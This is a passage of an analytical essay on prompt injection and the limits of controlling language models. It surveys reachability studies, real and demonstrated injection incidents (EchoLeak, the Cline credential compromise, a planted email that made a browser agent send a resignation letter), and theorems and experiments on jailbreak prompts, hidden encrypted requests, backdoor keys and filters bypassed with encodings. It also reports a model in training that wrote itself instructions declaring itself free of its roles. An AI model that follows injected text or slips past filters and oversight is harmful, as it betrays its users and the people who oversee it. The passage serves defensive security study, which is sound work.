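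Counting offers the shop little comfort, though, because a request for a refund is short and resembles text the model produces every day.

### Later studies

Bhargava and colleagues called for tests on other models and with longer prompts. Nobody appears to have repeated the k-ε measurement on larger models or on models trained to refuse harmful requests, so the percentages above are evidence only about the older models that were tested.

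Some later work studies similar tasks. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains one language model to write prompts that make another, usually Llama-3.1 8B, produce an exact string. The method favours fluent prompts, so its solutions are closer to what a person might type. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) studies whether a prompt can reproduce a whole chosen set of next-token probabilities, which Bhargava and colleagues had listed as an open problem. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) includes cases in which meaningless strings found by search made safety-trained models begin a reply with chosen words, which shows that refusal training does not remove all such inputs. These tasks differ from the one in 2023, so their results cannot be used to update its figures.

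### Sampling ordinary requests with GenCtrl

GenCtrl, the toolkit that Cheng and colleagues published in January 2026, treats a dialogue as a control process in which each time step is one turn of the conversation. The initial state is an opening text, and each later state is the model's latest reply. The control input is the user's next message. The readout measures a property of the reply, such as its length in characters or a formality score between 0 and 1 assigned by a separate program. The reachable set therefore contains measurements, whereas Bhargava and colleagues' reachable set contains tokens.

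A model that writes text can produce only a countable set of scores, so on a continuous scale it will almost never hit a requested value exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore settle for coarse-grained reachability. They divide the scale into N bins and accept any score within a tolerance γ of the target. They also disregard any bin that the chosen inputs hit with probability below a threshold p.

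Their theorem gives the number of samples m that will find all the remaining bins with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) ).

If a bin has probability at least p, then m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is needed because finding N bins takes at least N samples.

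With 10 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term is ln(0.005)/ln(0.99), or about 527.2, so 528 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues mostly used p = 0.05, which reduces the number to 104. When they checked that case 200 times on the model Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence.

Controllability is a stricter requirement because the same outcomes must be reachable from different starting points. The toolkit estimates a reachable set for each of many opening texts and keeps only the outcomes common to all of them. Cheng and colleagues wanted outcomes reachable from at least 90% of openings, which requires testing at least 57 openings at their settings. An outcome reachable from exactly 90% of openings would be reachable from all 57 with probability 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

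The tests used three small chat models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In the main task, a simulated user asked for a story with a given formality. If the story's formality score missed the target, the user replied that the text was too formal or too informal, quoted the score and the target, and asked again, for up to five turns. With a bare request, none of the models became fully controllable. When the request included five worked examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole formality range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The corrections often made the models overshoot. When asked for 96% formality, Qwen3-4B replied with sentences that scored above 99% on every try.

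Success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Gemma3-4B could be steered to 80% of the requested string lengths and 61% of the requested average word lengths, but it was not fully controllable when asked for an odd or even number. Qwen3-4B handled odd and even numbers perfectly but reached only 7% of the requested average word lengths. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed the controllability test, which checks each opening separately, so a model can fail it despite a good average.

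Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends heavily on the model, the task and the opening text. Larger models did better. Within the Qwen family, coverage of the formality scale rose with size up to the largest version tested, which has 14 billion parameters. That version's average error was still about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random replies would average 0.33. As The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* points out, the study left out frontier models such as GPT-5, so it does not show how far the improvement continues.

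### Searched and sampled reachability

Part of the contrast with 2023 comes from the tasks. Making one token the most probable continuation is different from writing a story that scores 0.75 for formality, so the two sets of percentages can't be converted into each other. The larger part comes from the inputs. Bhargava and colleagues asked whether any short input works, including strings that no customer would type, while Cheng and colleagues studied inputs from a stated distribution, which in the formality task meant requests built from one template, plus corrections. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that some input does produce the formality scores at both ends of the scale, but the template did not reliably get their models to those scores from every opening.

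Their guarantee has the same restriction, so the paper's description of missing outcomes as "unreachable" holds only for the chosen input distribution and threshold p. Suppose that one input in a million makes the shop's assistant issue an improper refund. The chance that 528 random inputs include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁵²⁸, or about 0.05%. The tester would almost certainly see no improper refund and could correctly report, with 95% confidence, that sampling had found every outcome with a probability of 1% or more. An attacker who searched for such an input and found one could then use it every time.

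Taking more samples does not close the gap. Lowering p to one in a million raises the requirement for ten bins to about 5.3 million samples, which is large but feasible. But if only one ten-token string works, the probability of drawing it under uniform sampling is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. A tester could instead draw inputs from a program that generates attacks, and Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial inputs as a future use. The guarantee would then apply only to the version of the program that was tested, so it would not cover an attacker who used a different one.

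People also find it hard to steer models towards outputs the models are known to be able to produce. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide the gap between what a user wants and what they get into two parts. The producibility gap is the distance between what the user wants and the best output the model can generate. The steerability gap is the distance between that best output and what the user gets. To isolate the steerability gap, they had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style, then asked people to get the model to produce the same rewritten headline. The target came from the model, so the producibility gap was zero.

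The participants had five attempts each, on five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first only about half the time. The rules made this harder than real use, since participants could use a word from the target in their prompts only if the original headline also contained it. An attacker faces no such rule and can ask the model to repeat something.

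A larger version of the study, with image generators, suggests that much of people's apparent skill came from having several tries. Their best image was closer to the target than their first, but a language model that reworded the first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images achieved 52% of that improvement in the same number of tries, and 87% in twenty. An outside seller who plants text in product titles and never sees a reply could also benefit from repeated attempts.

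A model can therefore be hard for its user to steer precisely and still be open to hostile steering. An honest customer of the shop may want a particular reply in a particular tone, and will ask for it in plain language two or three times before giving up. A dishonest customer can send any string, and needs only one output that triggers a payment. The search results from 2023 are imperfect evidence about the dishonest customer, who writes after the system prompt and normally cannot see the model's gradients. But poor results on GenCtrl's tasks are no evidence of safety, because a model that responds clumsily to ordinary requests may still be controllable by a carefully chosen input.

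## Why a deployed system cannot assume control of its inputs

A test on sampled inputs, like those Cheng and colleagues ran with GenCtrl, is evidence about future use only if future inputs come from the same distribution. The operator of a deployed language model can rarely count on that. The argument has four premises:

1. The system's function requires it to read text that other people wrote.
2. Some of those people are hostile, and the operator cannot tell in advance which ones.
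3. Any token in the context can affect any later output.
4. The model's separation of instructions from data comes from training and is imperfect.

The designer of a deployed system cannot assume that the distribution of inputs will stay fixed. Suppose a shop runs its support assistant on 10,000 old emails and finds two improper refunds, a rate of 0.02%. A dishonest customer then finds wording that works half the time and sends it 40 times. The shop pays about 20 improper refunds, up to £2,000 in all, even though the 0.02% rate was correct for the old emails.

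The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion, because they mean an opponent chooses part of the input and can change it after seeing how the system behaves. The other two are why this matters. If injected instructions had no effect on the model, the shop would not need to care who wrote them, although it would still have to deal with lies about broken kettles.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that early chatbots talked with a single user, while conversations with current products can include content from many sources. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser may encounter untrusted instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls this "an effectively unbounded surface area". A user who asks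 an agent to summarise their unread mail wants it to read messages from strangers too.

### Injections on the public web

Two studies from April 2026 searched for hostile text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches came from harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection.

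Many of the genuine injections were pranks, advertisements aimed at AI assistants, or attempts to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged these attempts crude and the destructive ones unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published only the relative change, so the absolute numbers may be small.

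*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in comments and other user contributions. In the team's 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance with injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and was about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

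These counts are a poor measure of the danger to any one system. Many of the injections protect a site's content or detect bots, so they may work against an agent's user without being criminal. But both studies found their candidates by matching known phrases, which would miss an attack written as ordinary business prose. An average over the whole web is also a weak basis for estimating the risk to a particular shop's inbox, because attackers put their text where the target will read it.

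Recorded incidents are also few. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) describes the August 2026 list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on a raw count of incidents. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but a lack of interest among attackers would also produce a low count. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) provides some evidence of interest. It reports that criminals advertise injection tools by subscription on closed forums, although an advertisement does not show that a tool works or that anyone has used it.

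### Demonstrations and attacks

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let a single email make Copilot send out confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* credits the discovery to the firm Aim Security. According to Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's own classifier for injected prompts. Their subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, which was in commercial use. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when Aim Security made it public in June 2025, and the entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists exploitation as "none" as of 14 June, so EchoLeak is a demonstration by researchers.

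In another demonstration, OpenAI attacked its own browser agent with a language model trained to write injections. The model could first test them on a simulator that returned the agent's reasoning and actions. In one attack, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

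In February 2026, an attack reached users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Since December, Cline had used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the reports posted on its page on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the model could run commands on the machine that hosted it. An instruction in a report's title could therefore start a chain of steps leading to the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

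A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January and made it public on 9 February, after Cline had failed to act. Cline removed the AI sorting within half an hour, but it deleted the wrong credential when replacing its credentials. On 17 February someone used the still-active credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

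Rizwan describes the injection only as something an attacker could have done. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an independent investigation, traces the break-in to an injected instruction in the title of a particular report. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but an intruder with the same credential could have published something far worse.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten further injections, which the security firm Forcepoint reported in April 2026. They were meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys. Real attackers wrote them, but finding them on a page does not show that any agent followed them.

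### Telling hostile text from the rest

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, observes that in most real cases it is clear which inputs are trusted. A user's command is trusted, for example, and an email from a stranger is not. This could be raised as an objection to the second half of premise 2, but the operator still does not know which of the untrusted text is hostile, and there is a large amount of it, nearly all harmless.

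Some attacks look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that reads like a colleague's message about a company restructuring. It worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, programs that screen inputs do not usually catch such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

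Screening inputs still helps. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attack program that adapted its attempts. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming content. An operator can therefore stop many hostile inputs but not all of them, and theorems also show limits on what filters can achieve.

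### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Premise 3 follows from how the model computes. Each new token can depend on every earlier token in the context, and the request and the attacker's text are "the same kind of tokens" (UT Austin lecture slides). Most tokens make little difference to most outputs, but the design does not rule out an effect from any of them. A designer could not simply remove this effect, either. In Gong and colleagues' example, the planning notes have to influence the announcement for it to include a starting time, and the attacker's instruction reaches the model through the same notes.

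Robustness then depends on how well the model separates instructions from data, which is the subject of premise 4. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, separate the two completely. The database engine fixes what the command will do before it inserts the visitor's text, so the text can serve only as a value to store or compare. The engine's code guarantees this separation, even for text that no attacker has tried yet.

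Language models can have part of this protection. Chen and colleagues point out that a well-written library for assembling the context, such as OpenAI's Harmony, ensures that no message can break out of its role. If a customer types the characters of a role marker, the model does not receive a real marker, so the boundary in the token sequence can be exact. But the model has no step that fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives, and the boundary affects the output only as far as training has taught the model to respect it. Attackers can also type imitation markers, which sometimes mislead the model.

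A database can store a customer's message without interpreting it, but the support assistant has to interpret the message, including any instructions it contains, such as a request to send the replacement kettle to a different address.

For these reasons, David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. He prefers to compare it with the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with greater privileges than their own into using those privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

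Measurements support the word "imperfect" in premise 4, but also show that training can greatly improve the separation. Chen and colleagues report that fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign, previously the best-defended model of its type, had single-digit success rates, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. On a benchmark of agent tasks, an attacker allowed up to 800 attempts per task succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against Chen and colleagues' own model.

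### Official and company statements

In December 2025, David C thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted better defaults only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build language models into most applications.

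Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic had called it "far from a solved problem" in November and said that no browser agent was immune. David C's claim is about a property of the technology, whereas OpenAI's is a forecast about a contest with adaptive attackers. Anthropic was describing its products at the time, while aiming for agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant risk.

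Neither company had withdrawn its position by the summer of 2026, but results had improved. In March, OpenAI put more weight on limiting the harm from successful attacks. It also expected a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though using one would not always be feasible or worth the cost. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

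Zero successes in 129 trials is a strong result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, even if future attacks resemble those in the test. The rate also depends on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

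Advice to designers has changed less than the numbers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. In its August list, OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary.

### Hard cases

Premise 1 can apply even to an assistant that reads only its company's own database, because outsiders write part of what many databases hold, such as the delivery notes in the shop's order records and the titles of the reports that Claude sorted for Cline. The premise fails only if every value the software passes on is one that the company's own programs generated, such as a price or date, or one that the software has checked against a fixed list.

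An authenticated user is a harder case because a login shows which account sent a message, but not whether the user pasted part of it from a web page. Chen and colleagues count a copied paragraph as untrusted, but they define the problem by assuming that the agent knows which parts of its input to trust, and pasted text normally arrives labeled as the user's. After Atlas launched in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a clipboard link could manipulate its agent, as Fortune (2025) reported. An interface could label pasted text separately, but users sometimes paste text, such as installation steps, that they want the agent to follow.

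Messages between agents raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the support assistant sends approved refunds to a second agent that makes the payments. A digital signature can prove that the assistant sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But a customer's email influenced that message, and the payment agent never sees the email, so it has even less information than the assistant for detecting a dishonest customer.

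An operator cannot assume that stored memory is safe just because the system wrote it. When a long task fills the context, many agents write a summary and continue from that, a step called compaction. Willison (2026) discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a model in training was adding a feature to some software. Without any outside attacker, the model ended its summary with instructions to itself, declaring that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots.

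A fixed menu of inputs makes premise 1 false. Suppose customers can choose only from 12 requests, and the software adds one of six order statuses and one of four product categories. The model can then receive 12 × 6 × 4 = 288 contexts. With greedy decoding, the shop can run all of them and read every reply in the system's reachable set. If customers make three choices in a row about the same order, there are 12³ × 24 = 41,472 possible conversations, which a program can still run. The shop would lose this certainty if it added a single free-text box or a product title from an outside seller.

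### Regaining control by reading less

Some deployments can therefore regain control of their inputs, but they lose whatever the excluded text made possible. Customers limited to a menu could not tell the shop that the kettle leaks only when full, or that a neighbour signed for the parcel. Cline stopped sorting reports automatically, and says that any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands.

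Partial restrictions preserve more of the assistant's usefulness but give the shop less control over its inputs. The shop could accept emails only from people who have placed an order, and let the assistant search only help articles that its staff wrote. This would exclude most strangers, but also anyone with a question before their first purchase, and the assistant could no longer use customers' reviews. The shop would face fewer possible attackers, but dishonest customers could still write in, so it would still not know the distribution of its inputs.

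OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, sign in only to the sites a task needs, and give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to deal with an inbox as it sees fit. Users who follow this advice make a similar trade, giving up much of the convenience of a general-purpose agent. For systems that have to read strangers' text, David C recommends using ordinary software to constrain what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

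## What the impossibility results prove

Several theorists have tried to prove that no defence can stop every hostile prompt. Their theorems are narrower than Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests; the article presents one of them as meaning that every defence can be bypassed. The theorems support three different claims that people often treat as one.

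### Possible, elicitable and findable

Suppose the shop fears that its assistant will request a refund that the policy forbids. This output is:

- possible, if the model gives it a probability above zero;
- elicitable, if some prompt makes it likely;
- findable, if an attacker can find such a prompt at an affordable cost.

An output can be possible without being elicitable. For example, if a model writes a bad sentence once in every million, at random, whatever its context contains, then no prompt makes bad sentences more likely. Even when an output is elicitable, a prompt that elicits it may not be findable. If a model grants any refund when the email contains a certain random 128-bit password, a working prompt exists, but an attacker who has to guess the password needs about 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts on average.

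Possibility is the easiest of the three to prove, because a GPT-style model never gives a token a probability of zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider whether safety training can change this. They call training support-preserving if every output that had a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. Training that only multiplies each output's probability by some positive factor and then rescales has this property. Their first theorem is that if harmful outputs had positive probability before such training, they still do afterwards, which follows because the product of two positive numbers is positive.

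The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on risk. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in a thousand, and training multiplies that by e⁻²⁰ while leaving the probabilities of other replies almost unchanged. The new probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹², or one reply in 500 billion. The shop could ignore the risk if the probability were this low for every email. But the theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it does not show how far a different prompt could raise the probability.

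### A badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about elicitability in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Soatto and colleagues had postulated that for any meaning, some prompt leads a well-trained model to it. Wolf and colleagues instead derive the existence of a prompt from assumptions about the model's probabilities.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and measure a model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of its next sentence. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of two components:

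P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. (This α is unrelated to the one in the self-attention theorem.) The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight α is above zero.
- After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋'s next sentence is at most γ, a negative number.
- P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊. This means that if someone draws a text from P₋ one sentence at a time, the expected value of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence is always above β, however many sentences came before.

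Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. A sufficient length for this prompt is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The logarithms are natural, and the unit of length is the sentence, not the token.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. Before any prompt, the odds in favour of P₋ are α to 1 − α, and a prompt s multiplies these odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If the attacker draws n sentences from P₋, the logarithm of this ratio is above nβ on average, so it must exceed nβ for at least one text of n sentences. Once P₋ has nearly all the weight, the model's next sentence almost certainly comes from P₋. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's average score then differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). The formula gives the prompt length at which this difference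 drops below ε.

When β = 1, ε = 0.01 and α is one in a million, the three logarithms are 13.8, 4.6 and 1.4, so 20 sentences are enough. The first 14 make the two components roughly equal in weight, and after all 20 the bad one outweighs the good one by almost 500 to 1. If α is instead one in a billion, 27 sentences are enough, so training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences to the sufficient length.

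Further theorems cover common defences. Under some extra assumptions, an opening prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the sufficient length roughly in proportion to its own length. The model's own well-behaved replies in a conversation have a similar effect. If the operator generates n replies and keeps the best one, the sufficient length grows by (log n)/β, which is under five sentences for 100 replies and β = 1.

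All these lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs. If the shop cut off every email after ten sentences, the theorem would no longer guarantee a working prompt in the example above, but one that short might still exist.

### Whether real models are such mixtures

One can always split a model's distribution into two components, for instance by sorting the sources of its training text into good and bad. The strong assumptions are that P₋ stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ at every length.

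A model that writes one bad sentence in a million at random does not meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose that every sentence scores either −1 or +1. P₋ must write a bad sentence more than half the time for its average score to be negative, so it gives a run of n bad sentences a probability above (1/2)ⁿ. The whole model would then have to give that run a probability above α × (1/2)ⁿ. It actually gives the run a probability of 10⁻⁶ⁿ, which is below that bound for large n, however small α is. The paper's abstract describes the theorem as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework", and that qualification matters because a positive probability alone is not enough for the theorem to apply.

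Safety training may produce a more realistic exception. Developers train models on conversations in which a user writes something hostile and the model refuses. If a model learns this pattern thoroughly, P₊ includes conversations that begin with long hostile text and end in refusal, so it predicts that text about as well as P₋ does. The text is then poor evidence for P₋, and the β assumption can fail. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though nobody has shown that training achieves it for every hostile text.

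Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used stand-ins. The well-behaved one was Llama 2 13B chat, and the badly behaved one was a version of it trained further to express disagreeable views. They estimated β at about 20 for this pair. They fed text from the badly behaved model to the ordinary chat model. From the early part of the curve, they predicted that about three sentences would make the chat model behave badly, and the observed number was similar. A default prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

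The experiment supports the mechanism for one model from 2023 and two kinds of opinion, disagreeable and anti-immigration. It did not test dangerous instructions or misuse of tools. The estimate of β was also about five times higher for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

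The theorem does not show that an attacker can find the prompt, because the construction draws sentences from P₋, which nobody has access to. The experiment is better evidence that an attacker can find it, since the stand-in for P₋ worked. But making the stand-in required the attacked model's weights, which the shop's customers do not have if the supplier keeps them private.

### Filters that run faster than the model

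Even if hostile prompts exist, an operator might block them before the model reads them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study such a filter. Its builders can train it on data and on the model's replies, but it does not have the model's weights and runs much faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

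Their main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computation to solve. The maker of a puzzle multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is the result of squaring r a total of t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help. Squaring t times raises r to the power 2ᵗ, and the maker can take a shortcut by first replacing that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1)(q − 1).

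With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40, takes the remainder, 24, and gets the same answer from 2²⁴ in five multiplications. This shortcut saves little work here, but an enormous amount when t is in the billions.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then packs the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose its words. If it uses the attacker's string instead, it writes a prompt that looks just as innocent. A specially constructed model, M′, recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

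The theorem states that for every model M and every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model M′ and a fast generator of hostile prompts with three properties:

- M′ responds to a hostile prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the hidden request.
- M′ responds to innocent prompts as M does, with rare exceptions.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the hostile prompts from innocent ones with more than a slight advantage.

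The proof of the last property is by contradiction. If a fast filter could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, someone could use it to tell a puzzle from random bits without doing the squarings, which the cryptographic assumption rules out.

"Much faster" here means that if the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes fewer than about tᵉ steps, where e is some constant below 1. If e were 0.5 and the model took 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps. It therefore does not cover a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model.

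### The specially constructed model

The main objection is that the theorem is about M′, a new program built around M. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that it does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, a co-author of the paper. The theorem does prove that hostile prompts can be found, since the generator is fast and needs no secret, but it proves this only for M′, so Quanta Magazine's "always" is too strong.

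Ball and colleagues concede that M′ may behave in a contrived way, but give several reasons to take the result seriously. One is that a regulator who imposes a filter without seeing any model's weights needs it to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the filter falls short. This argument is good when a regulator distrusts developers, but weaker when a shop has an honest supplier. Ball and colleagues also note that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

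The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments in which the researchers ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small filter models. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% with simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and between 78% and 92% with encodings. Quanta Magazine describes related work in which Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok decoded hidden requests and answered them.

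Like M′, real models can therefore read some things that their filters cannot. But an encoded request looks strange, so a filter could reject any text it cannot read, though it would also reject some honest users' prompts. A fast filter cannot distinguish the hostile prompts in the theorem from harmless ones.

Two variants of the theorem show that stronger filters also fail, including ones slower than the model. In the secret-key variant, the attacker and M′ share a key that the filter lacks. This variant assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and it needs no assumption for a single hostile prompt. The public-key variant assumes that public-key encryption exists. M′ has a key that everyone can read, including the filter. An attacker encrypts a request with this key, and only M′ can decrypt the result.

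Both variants get past any filter that cannot break the encryption, but only if someone has already given the model a matching key. That is a planted backdoor, which matters to the shop only if it has reason to distrust its supplier.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Recognising the harm takes far more computation than the filter can do. They suggest a real example of harm that is hard to judge, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

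### Filters that rewrite prompts or choose among replies

A filter could rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that rewriting can also fail, again for a constructed model, if the filter makes only edits that some text watermark would survive.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves, without cryptography, that a rewriting filter cannot make every output strictly safe if it is continuous, meaning it treats similar prompts similarly, and also preserves the model's usefulness by leaving safe prompts unchanged. Suppose prompts lie on a line ordered by the danger of the reply, with the safe ones below zero. The filter leaves every prompt below zero unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt at exactly zero unchanged. The reply to that prompt is on the safety threshold, so it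 is not strictly safe.

A reply exactly on the threshold may do no harm, so Bhatt and colleagues need further conditions to prove that some clearly unsafe region remains. Continuity is also an odd requirement for text, since changing one token can reverse a sentence's meaning and a filter may switch abruptly from accepting to refusing. Bhatt and colleagues prove parallel results for discrete prompts, and state that their theorems leave room for better training, different architectures and filters that sacrifice some usefulness.

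Dutt and colleagues make the broadest claim about filters. They argue that if harmful outputs are possible, there is a minimum rate above zero, the same for every filter that can query the model at most q times before selecting an output, at which harmful outputs get through.

As written, the proposition is false, because it does not require the filter to be useful. A filter that always replies "I can't help with that" makes no queries and lets no harmful output through. One of the paper's supporting theorems avoids this problem by comparing the filter with an ideal one that removes only harmful outputs, so a filter that refuses everything also counts as a failure. But that theorem, like those of Ball and colleagues, is about specially constructed models whose harmful outputs depend on a hidden key. Another theorem gives a lower bound proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of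 the harmful outputs and m is the number of queries. This bound shrinks towards zero as m grows, and the theorem also does not require the filter to be useful. The paper only sketches its proofs.

Dutt and colleagues put filters around several models and increased the number of queries from 1 to 64. With a filter that picks the reply with the fewest warning signs, the share of harmful replies from Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42% at 1 query to 28% at 16 and 26% at 64. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, it fell from 24% to 12% to 9%. They describe this as a plateau above zero, although the larger model's rate was still falling at 64 queries.

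A shortage of queries is unlikely to explain these results. If each of Llama's replies had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, a filter that recognised harm perfectly would fail only when all 16 replies were harmful, or about once in a million prompts. The actual failures must come from prompts that nearly always get a harmful reply, from a filter that cannot recognise harm, or from labelling errors. Both the filters and the labels relied on keywords, and Dutt and colleagues caution against treating the measured rates as definitive lower bounds.

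### Why the theorems leave room for limits on actions

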